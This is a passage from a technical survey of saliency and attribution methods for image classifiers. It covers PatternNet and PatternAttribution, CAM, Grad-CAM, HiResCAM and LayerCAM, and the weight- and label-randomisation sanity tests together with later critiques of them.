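The pattern depends on the data as well as the weights. The neuron h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) from the small network in the previous section has the same weights (1, −1) as the model here. If its inputs follow the signal-and-distractor example, its pattern is (1, 0), and removing the signal from the input (2, 1) gives the root point (1, 1), which yields the positive-only rule. If the two inputs are independent and vary equally, the formula gives the pattern (½, −½), and the root point becomes (1.5, 1.5), which yields the squared-weight rule. The two rules therefore correspond to different assumptions about the data,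 while the pattern method estimates the pattern from the data itself.

A ReLU complicates the estimate. Because it blocks negative values, the weights need to cancel the distractor only for inputs that activate the neuron, and the distractor can be different for the others. The two-component estimator therefore uses one pattern for each case:

S(x) = a₊ × y if y > 0, and a₋ × y otherwise

To find a₊, Kindermans and colleagues split the covariance into the contributions of active and inactive inputs and require the data and the signal to agree in each part. Writing E₊ for the average over the inputs that activate the neuron, the condition for that part is

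E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y] = E₊[sy] − E₊[s]E[y]

where s = a₊ × y is the signal. Solving for the pattern gives

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) / (wᵀE₊[xy] − wᵀE₊[x]E[y])

and the formula for a₋ has the same form.

Suppose the neuron with weights (1, −1) receives (1, 0) or (0, 1) equally often, plus a distractor (1, 1)e with mean zero. Its output is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, which the ReLU sets to zero. The linear estimator uses both cases and gives (½, −½). The two-component estimator gives a₊ = (1, 0), the signal when the neuron fires.

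Both estimators need the trained weights and a large, representative sample of inputs. They need no labels, because y is the neuron's own output.

### Two backward passes

PatternNet runs ordinary backpropagation but replaces each neuron's weights w with its pattern a₊. An inactive ReLU still blocks the signal, as it does for the gradient. The result estimates the signal in the input. For a photograph, it is displayed in the original color channels.

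PatternAttribution replaces the weights with the products w ⊙ a₊, where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. It produces a heat map of how much the signal at each pixel contributes to the logit. In terms of Deep Taylor decomposition, its root point is the neuron's input minus the estimated signal. The formula for a₊ ensures that wᵀa₊ = 1, so the products sum to 1. Each neuron therefore passes on exactly the relevance it receives, apart from any share for its bias, which the method sets to zero.

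The two methods differ most on inputs with zero weight. If the example had a third input x₃ = y with a weight of zero, its covariance with the output would equal that of x₁. The pattern would then be (1, 0, 1), so PatternNet would highlight x₃ even though it has no influence on the model. PatternAttribution would multiply the entry for x₃ by its zero weight and return (1, 0, 0).

For VGG-16, estimating the patterns took three to four hours on four graphics processors. After that, each map requires one backward pass. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) describes an implementation in iNNvestigate, a software library for attribution methods. The implementation loads a separate set of stored patterns for each network.

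### The experiments on ImageNet

Kindermans and colleagues tested the idea on a pretrained VGG-16. They fitted the estimators on the first half of the ImageNet training images and the readouts v on the second half. All results come from the 50,000 validation images.

The first experiment measured ρ for individual neurons, with random directions as the baseline. The paper regards DeconvNet and guided backpropagation as implicitly assuming that the weights give the signal direction. Using the weights this way removed some of the information from the remainder in the first layer, but was hardly better than a random direction in higher layers. The learned patterns removed much more throughout the network. The linear and two-component estimators performed about equally in all but one of the convolutional layers, and the two-component estimator was best in the final fully connected layers.

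This is fairly good evidence that weights and patterns diverge in a real network, so the objection applies beyond toy examples. It is weaker evidence that the patterns are the right explanation, because the estimators were designed to remove the covariance that ρ measures, and the test on held-out images shows only that they also remove it from new data. The measure also cannot detect a distractor left inside the estimated signal. An estimator that treats the whole input as signal leaves no remainder from which to predict the neuron's output, yet the basic LRP rule that the paper criticizes makes this same assumption. The paper leaves that estimator out of its comparison of ρ scores.

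The second experiment tested whole maps. It divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked them by their total attribution, and replaced the top 100 one after another with their mean color. That covers about 16% of an image. The faster the probability of the originally predicted class fell, the better the map. The results, from worst to best, were:

1. random order
2. linear estimator
3. weights as the signal direction
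4. whole input as signal (the basic LRP rule)
5. two-component estimator, by a large margin

The linear estimator did well on single neurons but came last among the real methods here, behind the weights, which had barely beaten chance in the first experiment. A good ρ for each neuron evidently does not guarantee a good map for the network. The comparison also left out the positive-only rule, which did much better than the basic rule in Gibaru and Nyiri's blurring test.

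Using this test to support the theory raises another difficulty. In the two-input example with x = (−1, −2), replacing x₂ with its mean of zero lowers the output from 1 to −1, while replacing x₁ raises it to 2. The test would give a better score to a map that ranks x₂ first, although x₂ contains no signal. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, make the same objection to removal tests in general.

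The paper claims that its methods are theoretically sound for linear models and give improved explanations for deep networks. The first claim follows from the derivation, provided the data are a sum of a signal and a distractor unrelated to it. The second is supported only by experiments and sharper-looking pictures, because the theory treats each neuron separately and doesn't cover combining the patterns across layers. Sixt and colleagues later found that PatternAttribution is among the methods that lose information about a network's later layers.

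### Explaining the model or the data

In the two-input example, changing x₂ alone changes the output, so the gradient correctly describes the model as a function. The pattern's zero for x₂ describes the data, where x₂ does not vary with the output.

Statisticians call an input such as x₂ a suppressor variable, meaning one that improves a prediction without being related to the target. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) give a medical example. A disease is equally common in both sexes, but the normal level of its blood marker differs between them. A good model will use the patient's sex to correct the marker, and a clinician who sees sex highlighted may wrongly conclude that it is a risk factor. Haufe and colleagues argue that for most purposes, including debugging and scientific discovery, a method should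 mark a feature only if it has a statistical association with the target. Gradients, LRP, Deep Taylor decomposition and integrated gradients violate this condition. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas showing that most of the methods they studied fail this way on a classification problem with only two features.

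The condition is reasonable for someone who wants to learn about the disease, but less suitable for someone who wants to know what the model does. The model uses x₂, so a map that assigns it zero is unfaithful to the model. If the sensor that supplies x₂ breaks, the predictions fail, which a reader could not anticipate from the map. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model may put weight on a protected attribute only to remove its influence from other features. A pattern map could likewise show zero for that attribute, and an auditor might wrongly infer that changing it alone would leave the decision unchanged.

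Patterns also make maps less specific to the image. For a linear model, the signal estimate is the pattern a times the output y, so maps for different inputs differ only by a scale factor. In a ReLU network, the image affects the map mainly by determining which neurons are active. Wilming, Budding and colleagues observed the linear case in practice. PatternNet and PatternAttribution maps for a single image closely matched the dataset's average map and barely resembled the image.

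### Later tests and a successor

The two methods nevertheless achieved their best results on the same benchmark. It consisted of 100 artificial datasets of 8-by-8-pixel images. The signal occupied two areas on the left, and a distractor overlapped one of them and extended to the right. At the highest signal strength, PatternNet and PatternAttribution separated signal pixels from the rest almost perfectly, while LRP and Deep Taylor decomposition also marked the right-hand side. But the benchmark defines the correct pixels by their statistical relation to the class, and PatternNet computes essentially that relation for a linear model.

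Nonlinear problems are harder for both methods. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) trained networks to classify images by the T-shaped and L-shaped blocks they contained, on a noisy background. The pattern methods again did well when the problem was linear, but they lost this advantage in most nonlinear versions, and did worse when the shapes moved than when they stayed in place. They came first on one nonlinear task, in which every image contained both shapes at fixed positions and the class depended on whether the shapes had the same sign. That task favors methods that reproduce the dataset's typical signal.

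Results were mixed on brain recordings, the kind of data for which the pattern formula was first used. In *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition*, Mayor-Torres, Medina-DeVilliers and colleagues (2021) recorded the electrical brain activity of 88 participants, 40 of them autistic, as they viewed faces, and trained networks to identify the emotion each face expressed from these recordings. They then removed the features that each method ranked highest and retrained the networks. For PatternNet, the loss of accuracy did not differ significantly from the loss after removing random features. The best method varied with the settings, and the researchers recommended a variant of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients because it is the easiest to implement.

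Distractors may also explain less of the attribution error on photographs than the theory suggests. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, added a translucent watermark to pictures of cats and dogs and tested five methods, none of them based on patterns. All five highlighted the watermark, even for networks that had never seen one in training and so could not have learned to cancel it.

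PatternLocal, which Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, introduced, applies the pattern formula to the whole model instead of to each neuron. It first approximates the model near one input by a linear function with weights w, then computes

a = cov(x, wᵀx) / (var(wᵀx) + λ)

over the training data, giving more weight to examples close to that input. The constant λ stabilizes the estimate. Using the approximation's output instead of the true label keeps the explanation tied to the model.

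Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate this with x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where the class depends on the sign of s₁ × s₂. The best classifier uses (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), so its gradient with respect to x₃ is generally nonzero, while PatternLocal gives x₃ a score of zero. They state that this zero score holds for any weighting that treats all directions alike, but their calculation uses the covariances of the full dataset. If only very close examples count, the inputs vary almost equally in every direction, so a becomes proportional to w again and x₃ gets a nonzero score.

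PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods in the nonlinear tasks on the T and L images, but simple edge detectors matched or beat it when the shapes moved over a smooth, correlated background. The comparison did not include PatternNet. PatternLocal requires the training images to be roughly aligned, which Gjølbye and colleagues consider realistic for standardized medical scans but not for ordinary photographs.

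## Grad-CAM and LayerCAM

The methods described so far carry their scores back to the pixels. Class activation mapping (CAM) and the methods based on it stop at a convolutional layer and enlarge that layer's scores to the size of the image. The result is usually a smooth patch of color over part of the image instead of scattered bright pixels.

A convolutional layer outputs a stack of feature maps, one per channel. Each map is a small grid showing how strongly one learned pattern occurs at each location. VGG-16 halves the resolution four times before its last convolutional layer, so a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 512 grids of 14 by 14 locations. Below, Aₖ(p) is the activation of channel k at location p, N is the number of locations, and S is again the logit.

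### CAM, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM

Zhou and colleagues introduced CAM in 2015 for networks with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer, global average pooling replaces each feature map with its average, and a single linear layer turns the averages into logits. If wₖ is the weight from channel k to the class being explained, then

S = Σₖ wₖ × (1/N) Σₚ Aₖ(p) + b

Swapping the two sums gives the amount that each location adds, and this is the map:

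CAM(p) = Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(p)

The average of the map plus the bias equals the logit exactly. Enlarging the map is less certain, because it assumes that a location on the grid corresponds to the same place in the photograph. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "a huge leap of trust", but a defensible one, because convolutional networks preserve information about position. They preserve it only roughly, since a single location in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 can receive input from a patch 196 pixels wide, most of the width of the photograph.

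Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2016, does not need the special ending. It takes the gradient of the logit with respect to every activation in the chosen layer and averages it over all locations, which gives one weight per channel:

αₖ = (1/N) Σₚ ∂S/∂Aₖ(p)

Grad-CAM(p) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(p))

The ReLU removes locations that count against the class on balance. Software then usually rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, so weak evidence can look as bright as strong evidence.

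In a network with the ending CAM requires, the gradient is wₖ/N at every location of channel k, so averaging it changes nothing and Grad-CAM gives the CAM map up to a constant factor. The ImageNet results listed in Wizwand's *Weakly-supervised Localization on ILSVRC 2015 (val)* fit this. An answer counts as correct only if both the class and the box around the object are right. On GoogLeNet, which has the required ending, both methods had a top-5 error of 49.34%. On VGG-16, which does not, the errors were 46.41% for Grad-CAM, 45.14% for CAM on a modified network, and 51.46% for the plain gradient.

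Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail by multiplying two maps pixel by pixel:

Guided Grad-CAM = enlarged Grad-CAM map × guided backpropagation map

In Guided Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM determines only which region is highlighted. The detail inside that region can look like a precise drawing of the evidence for a class, but it comes from guided backpropagation, whose maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights.

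### The objection to averaging

Draelos and Carin (2020) argued in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that averaging the gradients can make Grad-CAM highlight places the model did not use. Suppose a channel has an activation of 1 at two locations, with a gradient of 2 on the left and 0 on the right. The activation on the right has no effect on the logit. But the average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM gives both locations a score of 1.

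Averaging the gradients can also hide evidence. If they are +1 on the left and −1 on the right, they average to zero and the map is blank, even though the left location raises the logit and the right one lowers it.

HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels:

HiResCAM(p) = Σₖ ∂S/∂Aₖ(p) × Aₖ(p)

This is gradient times input, applied to feature maps instead of pixels. In a ReLU network, running the basic LRP rule backward and stopping at this layer would give the same scores.

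Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM is exact for networks that end in one fully connected layer. Such a layer has a separate weight wₖ(p) for every channel and location, so the logit is

S = Σₚ Σₖ wₖ(p) × Aₖ(p) + b

The gradient with respect to Aₖ(p) is wₖ(p), so HiResCAM(p) is the sum of the terms that location p contributes. Grad-CAM replaces each weight in a channel with the channel's average weight, which the network never computes.

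The proof covers fewer practical cases than the paper's title suggests. ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, three common families of classifiers, end in global average pooling and one linear layer, so HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and CAM give identical maps at the last convolutional layer. Draelos and Carin had to alter a ResNet and a DenseNet to see any difference. They claim no guarantee for HiResCAM or Grad-CAM in networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. Also, the "locations" in the proof are cells of the last feature map, and each cell may depend on a large part of the photograph.

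Their experiment used the 1,449 validation photographs of PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection with outlines drawn around objects of 20 classes. They measured the distance between each map and the locations the model had used. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily zero for every class, because they defined the correct map by the same products that HiResCAM computes. The useful result is Grad-CAM's average distance, which was above zero for all classes and ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes on the altered ResNet. In examples from chest CT scans, Grad-CAM made it seem that a network had recognised lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall, whereas HiResCAM marked the lungs.

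*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) supports the objection with a test that does not depend on HiResCAM's definition. It arranges several photographs in a grid and gives each its own classification head, which the other photographs cannot influence. In one example, Grad-CAM still marked a butterfly in a part of the grid that could not have affected the output. Averaging would explain this error, because Grad-CAM applies a channel's positive weight wherever that channel is active.

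### How LayerCAM weights each location

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) raised a different objection in *LayerCAM*, that the last layer's grid is too coarse for tasks that need accurate outlines. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Grad-CAM works less well on them. A channel in an early layer may respond to every vertical edge, whether it belongs to the object or to a fence behind it, and Grad-CAM's single weight per channel cannot separate the two. *Bagging Regional Classification Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2022) found that Grad-CAM's maps from the first two blocks of a ResNet were noisier than those from later blocks.

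LayerCAM weights each location by the positive part of its own gradient:

LayerCAM(p) = ReLU(Σₖ ReLU(∂S/∂Aₖ(p)) × Aₖ(p))

An edge on the object can now count while a similar edge on the fence does not, if their gradients differ. Jiang and colleagues could therefore compute maps at several depths and fuse them into one, taking the rough position from the late layers and the detail from the early ones. Users have to choose the layers. In *Poly-CAM*, Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022) used the layers where the resolution changes and applied the recommended rescaling to the maps from the first two.

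If the activations are never negative, as they are after a ReLU, LayerCAM is simply the sum of HiResCAM's positive terms. The following examples compare the methods when every activation is 1, before any final ReLU:

| Gradients | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | LayerCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel, two locations: +1 and −1 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| One channel, two locations: 2 and 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
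| Two channels, one location: +1 and −2 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

LayerCAM avoids both errors that averaging causes, but it makes a new one in the last row. The two channels together contribute −1 to the class logit, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would leave the location blank after the final ReLU. LayerCAM drops the −2 before adding, so it marks the location as evidence for the class.

A competing class with the opposite gradients, −1 and +2, would get a score of 2 at the same location. LayerCAM would then mark the location as evidence for both classes, much as the positive-only rule does with x₂ in the small network. But the positive-only rule discards negative contributions at every layer, while LayerCAM discards them only once, after computing the true gradients at the chosen layer.

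*Relevance-CAM* (2021) attributes the noise in the intermediate layers to the gradients themselves and instead uses relevance propagation to obtain the weights.

### Finding the object and explaining the decision

Jiang and colleagues designed LayerCAM for weakly supervised tasks, in which a system learns to find or outline objects from whole-image labels alone. They applied the fused maps to object localisation, semantic segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel) and defect detection. They reported that the maps were more effective and reliable than those from existing methods.

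Later comparisons by other researchers show that LayerCAM has a modest advantage over Grad-CAM that depends on the network. Englebert and colleagues used 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They restored pixels to a blurred copy of each photograph in order of their score, highest first, and also blurred the pixels of the original in the same order. They then subtracted the average probability of the class during blurring from the average during restoration, so a higher result is better. On VGG-16, LayerCAM scored 0.44 and Grad-CAM 0.40. On ResNet-50, both scored 0.35. The advantage may have disappeared because ResNet-50 ends in global average pooling, so Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging at the last layer. Englebert and colleagues also judged LayerCAM's maps to be sharper but noisier than those of ordinary CAM methods.

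*Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) compared maps from different layers of VGG-16 with object outlines in ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with segmentation labels. It also measured how much a map could change when the input changed slightly.

| Method and layer | Attribution inside the object | Highest-scoring pixel on the object | Sensitivity to small input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
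| LayerCAM, layer 2 | 0.580 | 0.855 | 5.51 |
| LayerCAM, layer 14 | 0.576 | 0.798 | 2.66 |
| Grad-CAM++, layer 30 | 0.564 | 0.827 | 0.40 |
| Guided backpropagation, layer 2 | 0.632 | 0.883 | 0.57 |
| Random map | 0.425 | 0.458 | not measured |

Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that uses higher-order derivatives to compute the channel weights. LayerCAM located objects about as well from the second layer as Grad-CAM++ did from the end of the convolutional part, so early layers are usable, but LayerCAM's map was nearly 14 times as sensitive to small changes. The LayerCAM formula that Zimmermann and Loho print does not remove negative gradients. Without that step, the method would be HiResCAM followed by a ReLU, so these figures may not describe Jiang and colleagues' version exactly.

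Guided backpropagation did better than LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ in both localisation columns, although it discards evidence against the class by design. Eigen-CAM located objects better than Grad-CAM in the examples in *Eigen-CAM* (2020), although MMPretrain's *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization* describes it as having "no class discrimination". It is the first principal component of the activations, roughly the pattern that accounts for most of their variation. A map computed without reference to any class can still find the object if the object activates the layer more strongly than the background does.

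Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted tests that score a map by its overlap with the object, because a network may use the background. Draelos and Carin reject such tests outright as a measure of how correct an explanation is. Overlap can also mislead when the network does use the object, because it may need only a small part of it. *MinMaxCAM* (2021) notes that CAM maps from VGG networks often cover only the most distinctive region. This is a fault for segmentation, and researchers have developed many ways to spread the map over the rest of the object, but the small region may be the correct explanation.

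Grad-CAM's maps reflect the network's calculation less accurately than HiResCAM's, but they overlapped more with the true object outlines. Mean overlap, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM on the altered ResNet, and 29.4% and 28.9% on the altered DenseNet. Draelos and Carin suspect that Grad-CAM's averaging spreads its maps beyond the places the network used, which happens to cover more of the object. They also showed 250 pairs of maps to paid online workers, with five workers answering each question. For most classes, the workers more often chose Grad-CAM's map as the larger and the more focused on the object.

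Overlap is useful once a map is known to be exact, because a low value then suggests that the network relies on the background. Draelos and Carin concluded from HiResCAM's low overlap that both of their networks made some use of the background and of objects that tend to appear together.

### Randomisation tests of LayerCAM

A weight randomisation test can expose a method that finds objects regardless of what the network learned. Grad-CAM generally does well in such tests, most recently in *FedXCrop* (2026), where its maps for a trained crop-disease classifier had a correlation of 0.18 with its maps for the fully randomised classifier. LayerCAM did worse in Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal's *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG* (2023).

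One study used simulated electrical recordings from the scalp, so the researchers knew which part of each recording contained the signal. Each recording lasted one second and had 250 time points on 62 channels. The researchers trained separate convolutional networks for three tasks: distinguishing signals by their timing and shape, by their frequency band, and by the side of the brain they came from. They tested twelve attribution methods at five noise levels. They then randomised either the network's weights or the training labels, computed new maps, and compared these with the originals using correlation and SSIM, a measure of how alike two images are.

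LayerCAM was fairly accurate on the original networks in two of the three tasks. In the timing task, it was less accurate than DeepLIFT, LRP and gradient times input but more accurate than Grad-CAM, whose last layer is too coarse in time. It was also accurate about which scalp channels mattered, though less so than Grad-CAM. In the frequency task, it was among the four least accurate methods. LayerCAM's maps stayed similar to the originals after the weights were randomised in all three tasks, and after the labels were shuffled in the timing and frequency tasks. Grad-CAM's maps changed as they should in every task.

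LayerCAM's clipping of negative gradients may explain part of this difference. The convolutional layers in these networks had 32 channels. If all 32 have an activation of 1 at some location, and each gradient is randomly +1 or −1 with equal probability, the signed sum varies around zero, typically by about 6. LayerCAM keeps only the positive terms, so its score is about 16, give or take 3, for any class. The score also scales with the activations, so with random gradients the map mostly reproduces the pattern of activation, which even untrained filters derive partly from the input. Grad-CAM++ also clips negative gradients, and it was one of the least reliable methods in the study.

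The result does not carry over directly to photographs, because the plain gradient also failed these tests on simulated recordings, although it had passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests on images. The LayerCAM maps also combined all the convolutional layers, including early ones whose activations stay close to the input, so a map from the last layer alone might respond more to randomisation.

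## Experiments that randomise weights or labels

The randomisation tests that LayerCAM failed on simulated recordings come from the 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues. They rest on comparing a trained network with a copy that has random weights. Both have the same architecture and receive the same photograph, but only the trained one has learned to recognise anything. If an attribution method gives the same map for both, the map cannot depend on what the network learned.

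A method that fails in this way is unsuitable for any task whose answer depends on the trained weights, such as finding out why a classifier makes a particular mistake. Its maps may still reflect the architecture, which the trained and randomised networks share. This information has some value because convolutional networks can process images usefully even without training on a large dataset. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work in which randomly initialised networks, trained on a single image, removed noise from it or filled in missing parts.

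Passing a randomisation test proves much less than failing one. A method that ignored the network and returned new random noise each time would pass, because no two of its maps would look alike. A reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues similarly noted that the tests can identify bad explanations but can't really identify good ones.

### Replacing the trained weights

The weight randomisation test has two versions. In the cascading version, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the trained weights one layer at a time, from the output down to the input, and computed a new map after each step. In the other version, they randomised a single layer and left the rest unchanged to isolate that layer's influence on the map.

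For photographs, they used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with a top-5 accuracy of 93.9%. They randomised it in 17 steps, one block of layers at a time, replacing the biases and normalisation parameters along with the weights. They drew the new values from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results. They also trained two kinds of small network on the handwritten digits of MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. One kind had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, and reached 99.2% accuracy on MNIST. The other had three fully connected layers and reached 98.7%.

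The small network from the earlier examples shows why randomising even the top layer should change a map. Its logit A = 2h₁ + h₂ has the gradient (3, −1) at the input (2, 1). If the top weights are randomised to, for example, −1 for h₁ and 2 for h₂, the gradient becomes (1, 3), although the hidden neurons respond to the input as before. In Inception v3, randomising the top layer turns the score for "junco", the bird in the paper's main example, into a random mixture of well-trained features. A map that stays the same after this step cannot explain why the trained network classified the bird as a junco.

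### How to measure whether two maps are alike

Adebayo and colleagues compared each new map with the original by eye and with four measures:

- Spearman rank correlation of the scores, which checks whether the two maps rank the pixels in the same order
- Spearman rank correlation of the absolute values, which ignores whether a pixel counts for or against the class
- SSIM, which compares the average, spread and pattern of values within small windows, here 5 pixels wide
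- correlation of histograms of gradients, which record the directions in which brightness changes in each 16-by-16-pixel cell of a map (these "gradients" run across the picture and are not the network's derivatives)

The first two can disagree completely. A map and its negative have a signed correlation of −1 and an absolute correlation of 1.

Adebayo and colleagues compared random noise with the maps for 50 ImageNet photographs to find out what unrelated maps would score. The scores on all four measures were within about 0.005 of zero. Noise is a suitable baseline for the plain gradient, but it sets too low a baseline for methods that multiply by the input, because two such maps of the same photograph both include that photograph, whatever the networks compute.

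They also rescaled each map to run from −1 to 1 before comparing or displaying it. This hides changes in overall size, such as the change in the total of the integrated gradients scores when the weights are randomised.

### Which maps changed with the weights

The plain gradient passed the weight-randomisation test. On Inception v3, the signed correlation between its original and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

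Adebayo and colleagues report that Grad-CAM also passed, but their measures do not all agree. By SSIM on Inception v3, Grad-CAM's maps were among those that changed least, close to those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, so by SSIM alone it would have failed with them. This is probably because Grad-CAM's maps are smooth patches, so two maps can match in most small windows even when they highlight different places. Later work, including the test of a crop-disease classifier in *FedXCrop*, supports the conclusion that Grad-CAM passes.

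Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight randomisation test. Adebayo and colleagues reported that the maps from these methods did not change on any network or dataset, however many layers they randomised. A bug in their code explains part of this result.

With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights. The maps also still resembled the originals by absolute correlation, SSIM and the histogram measure, but the signed correlation fell to about zero at the same early point as for the plain gradient.

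To find the cause, Adebayo and colleagues took the network out of the experiment. They multiplied ImageNet photographs by two unrelated random vectors, u and v, in place of gradients, and compared the two products. The products still resembled each other, because the photograph dominated both. A short calculation shows why the sign makes such a difference. The absolute size of each score is a product, so its logarithm is a sum:

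ln |xᵢuᵢ| = ln |xᵢ| + ln |uᵢ|

Both maps contain the term ln |xᵢ|, so across the pixels their logarithms have a correlation of

var(ln |x|) / (var(ln |x|) + var(ln |u|))

If u and v are Gaussian, var(ln |u|) is about 1.2. In an image whose pixel values typically vary by a factor of three around their middle value, ln |xᵢ| has about the same variance. For two unrelated networks, the correlation between ln |xᵢuᵢ| and ln |xᵢvᵢ| is then 0.5. The signed scores xᵢuᵢ and xᵢvᵢ agree in sign only half of the time, so their correlation averages zero.

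Large blank areas, which make up most of an MNIST image, raise the absolute correlation further. If half of the pixels are zero in both maps and the rest are in random order, the rank correlation of the absolute values is 0.86.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients do respond to the weights, but a viewer may not be able to see it. In a map of absolute values, the bird looks much the same for a trained network and a random one. Separate colors for positive and negative scores make the difference visible, although someone looking mainly for the outline of a bird could still miss it. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that visual inspection alone cannot distinguish networks with the same structure but very different weights.

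### Training on shuffled labels

No one would use a network with random weights, so the label randomisation test instead compares two trained networks. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might have the label 7, and trained a network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of them. It could do this only by memorising the labels, and on new images it did no better than guessing. They then computed maps for the same test images with this network and with one trained on the true labels.

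In their medical example, someone trains a network on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its maps look the same as those from a network trained on the real diagnoses, the maps explain nothing about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's maps broke up into more separate pieces. Guided backpropagation's maps changed visibly in this test, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit for the network trained on shuffled labels, which would look reasonable to anyone who expected the digit to matter. In the maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients, many scores changed sign but the shape of the digit remained. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate ones. The effect was strongest on MNIST, where the background is zero, but it also appeared on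 Fashion MNIST.

The label test is a weaker basis for rejecting a method than the weight test. A reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues objected that a network may use the same features to memorise an image as to classify it. If so, a faithful map could look similar whether the network was trained on true or random labels. The reviewer still expected some difference, and after the authors replied, still thought the paper lacked a thorough discussion of the point. The published label experiments also cover only the small networks, on simple pictures with plain backgrounds. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue more broadly that the tasks used in these experiments confound the results.

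### The comparison with edge detectors

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no model and no training, so it would necessarily fail both tests. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps and found that some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it. They also multiplied photographs by the detector's output, which blanks out everything except the edges, and computed saliency maps for the resulting images. For guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, these maps looked much like those for the complete photographs.

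Highlighted edges are persuasive because they tend to fall on the objects people expect a classifier to use. A person who sees a bird's outline highlighted will readily accept it as the reason the classifier answered "junco".

Adebayo and colleagues traced the resemblance to convolution itself, using the simplest network that has any. A single filter w of 3 by 3 weights slides over a gray image, a ReLU follows, and the output is the sum over all positions:

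S(x) = Σ over all positions of ReLU(w ∗ x)

Let a be 1 at the positions where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. The gradient for the pixel at (i, j) is then

∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ × wₖₗ, with k and l running from −1 to 1

The gradient at a pixel depends on the image only through which of the nine ReLUs around that pixel are active. In an evenly lit area they are all active or all inactive, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. Near an edge, only some are active, so the gradient differs.

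One row of pixels is enough to see this happen. Take the filter (−1, 3, −1) and a row that is dark on the left and bright on the right, continuing in the same way beyond both ends:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Filter output | 1 | 1 | 1 | −7 | 17 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Active (1) or not (0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
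| Gradient with the filter (1, −3, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network in the last row has exactly the opposite weights, yet its gradient stands out at the same three pixels. Two different networks can therefore both produce maps that trace the edge without any training.

This explains why the maps look as they do, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. The numbers in the table are the true gradients, so the output does respond differently to pixels near the edge. A reviewer objected at the time that a network with one convolutional layer is essentially an edge detector followed by pooling, so edges in its explanation may be correct. Another reviewer saw only a partial resemblance to an edge detector. The derivation also covers only one layer, and Adebayo and colleagues say only that a similar principle may apply to deeper networks.

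The effect can fade in other architectures, as the plain gradient shows. For a linear model, the gradient equals the weights, so random weights produce pure noise and the method passes the randomisation test. Gradient times input, applied to the same model, produces the input photograph covered in noise.

### The bug, and what remains of the result

When Sixt and colleagues repeated the weight test in 2020, their guided backpropagation maps did not match the published ones. They confirmed a bug in the original implementation that kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical while the early layers were randomised. In a correction published with their code, Adebayo and colleagues withdrew the claim that guided backpropagation is completely invariant to the weights, because randomising the lower layers does distort the map. They add that the paper's overall findings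 are unchanged.

The finding about the higher layers still holds, and independent work supports it. Sixt and colleagues ran the test on 200 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. When they randomised the last layer of VGG-16, guided backpropagation's maps stayed identical. Since that layer computes the class scores from the features below it, a map that does not depend on it cannot explain the choice of class. Most LRP rules and PatternAttribution also failed the test, while DeepLIFT passed.

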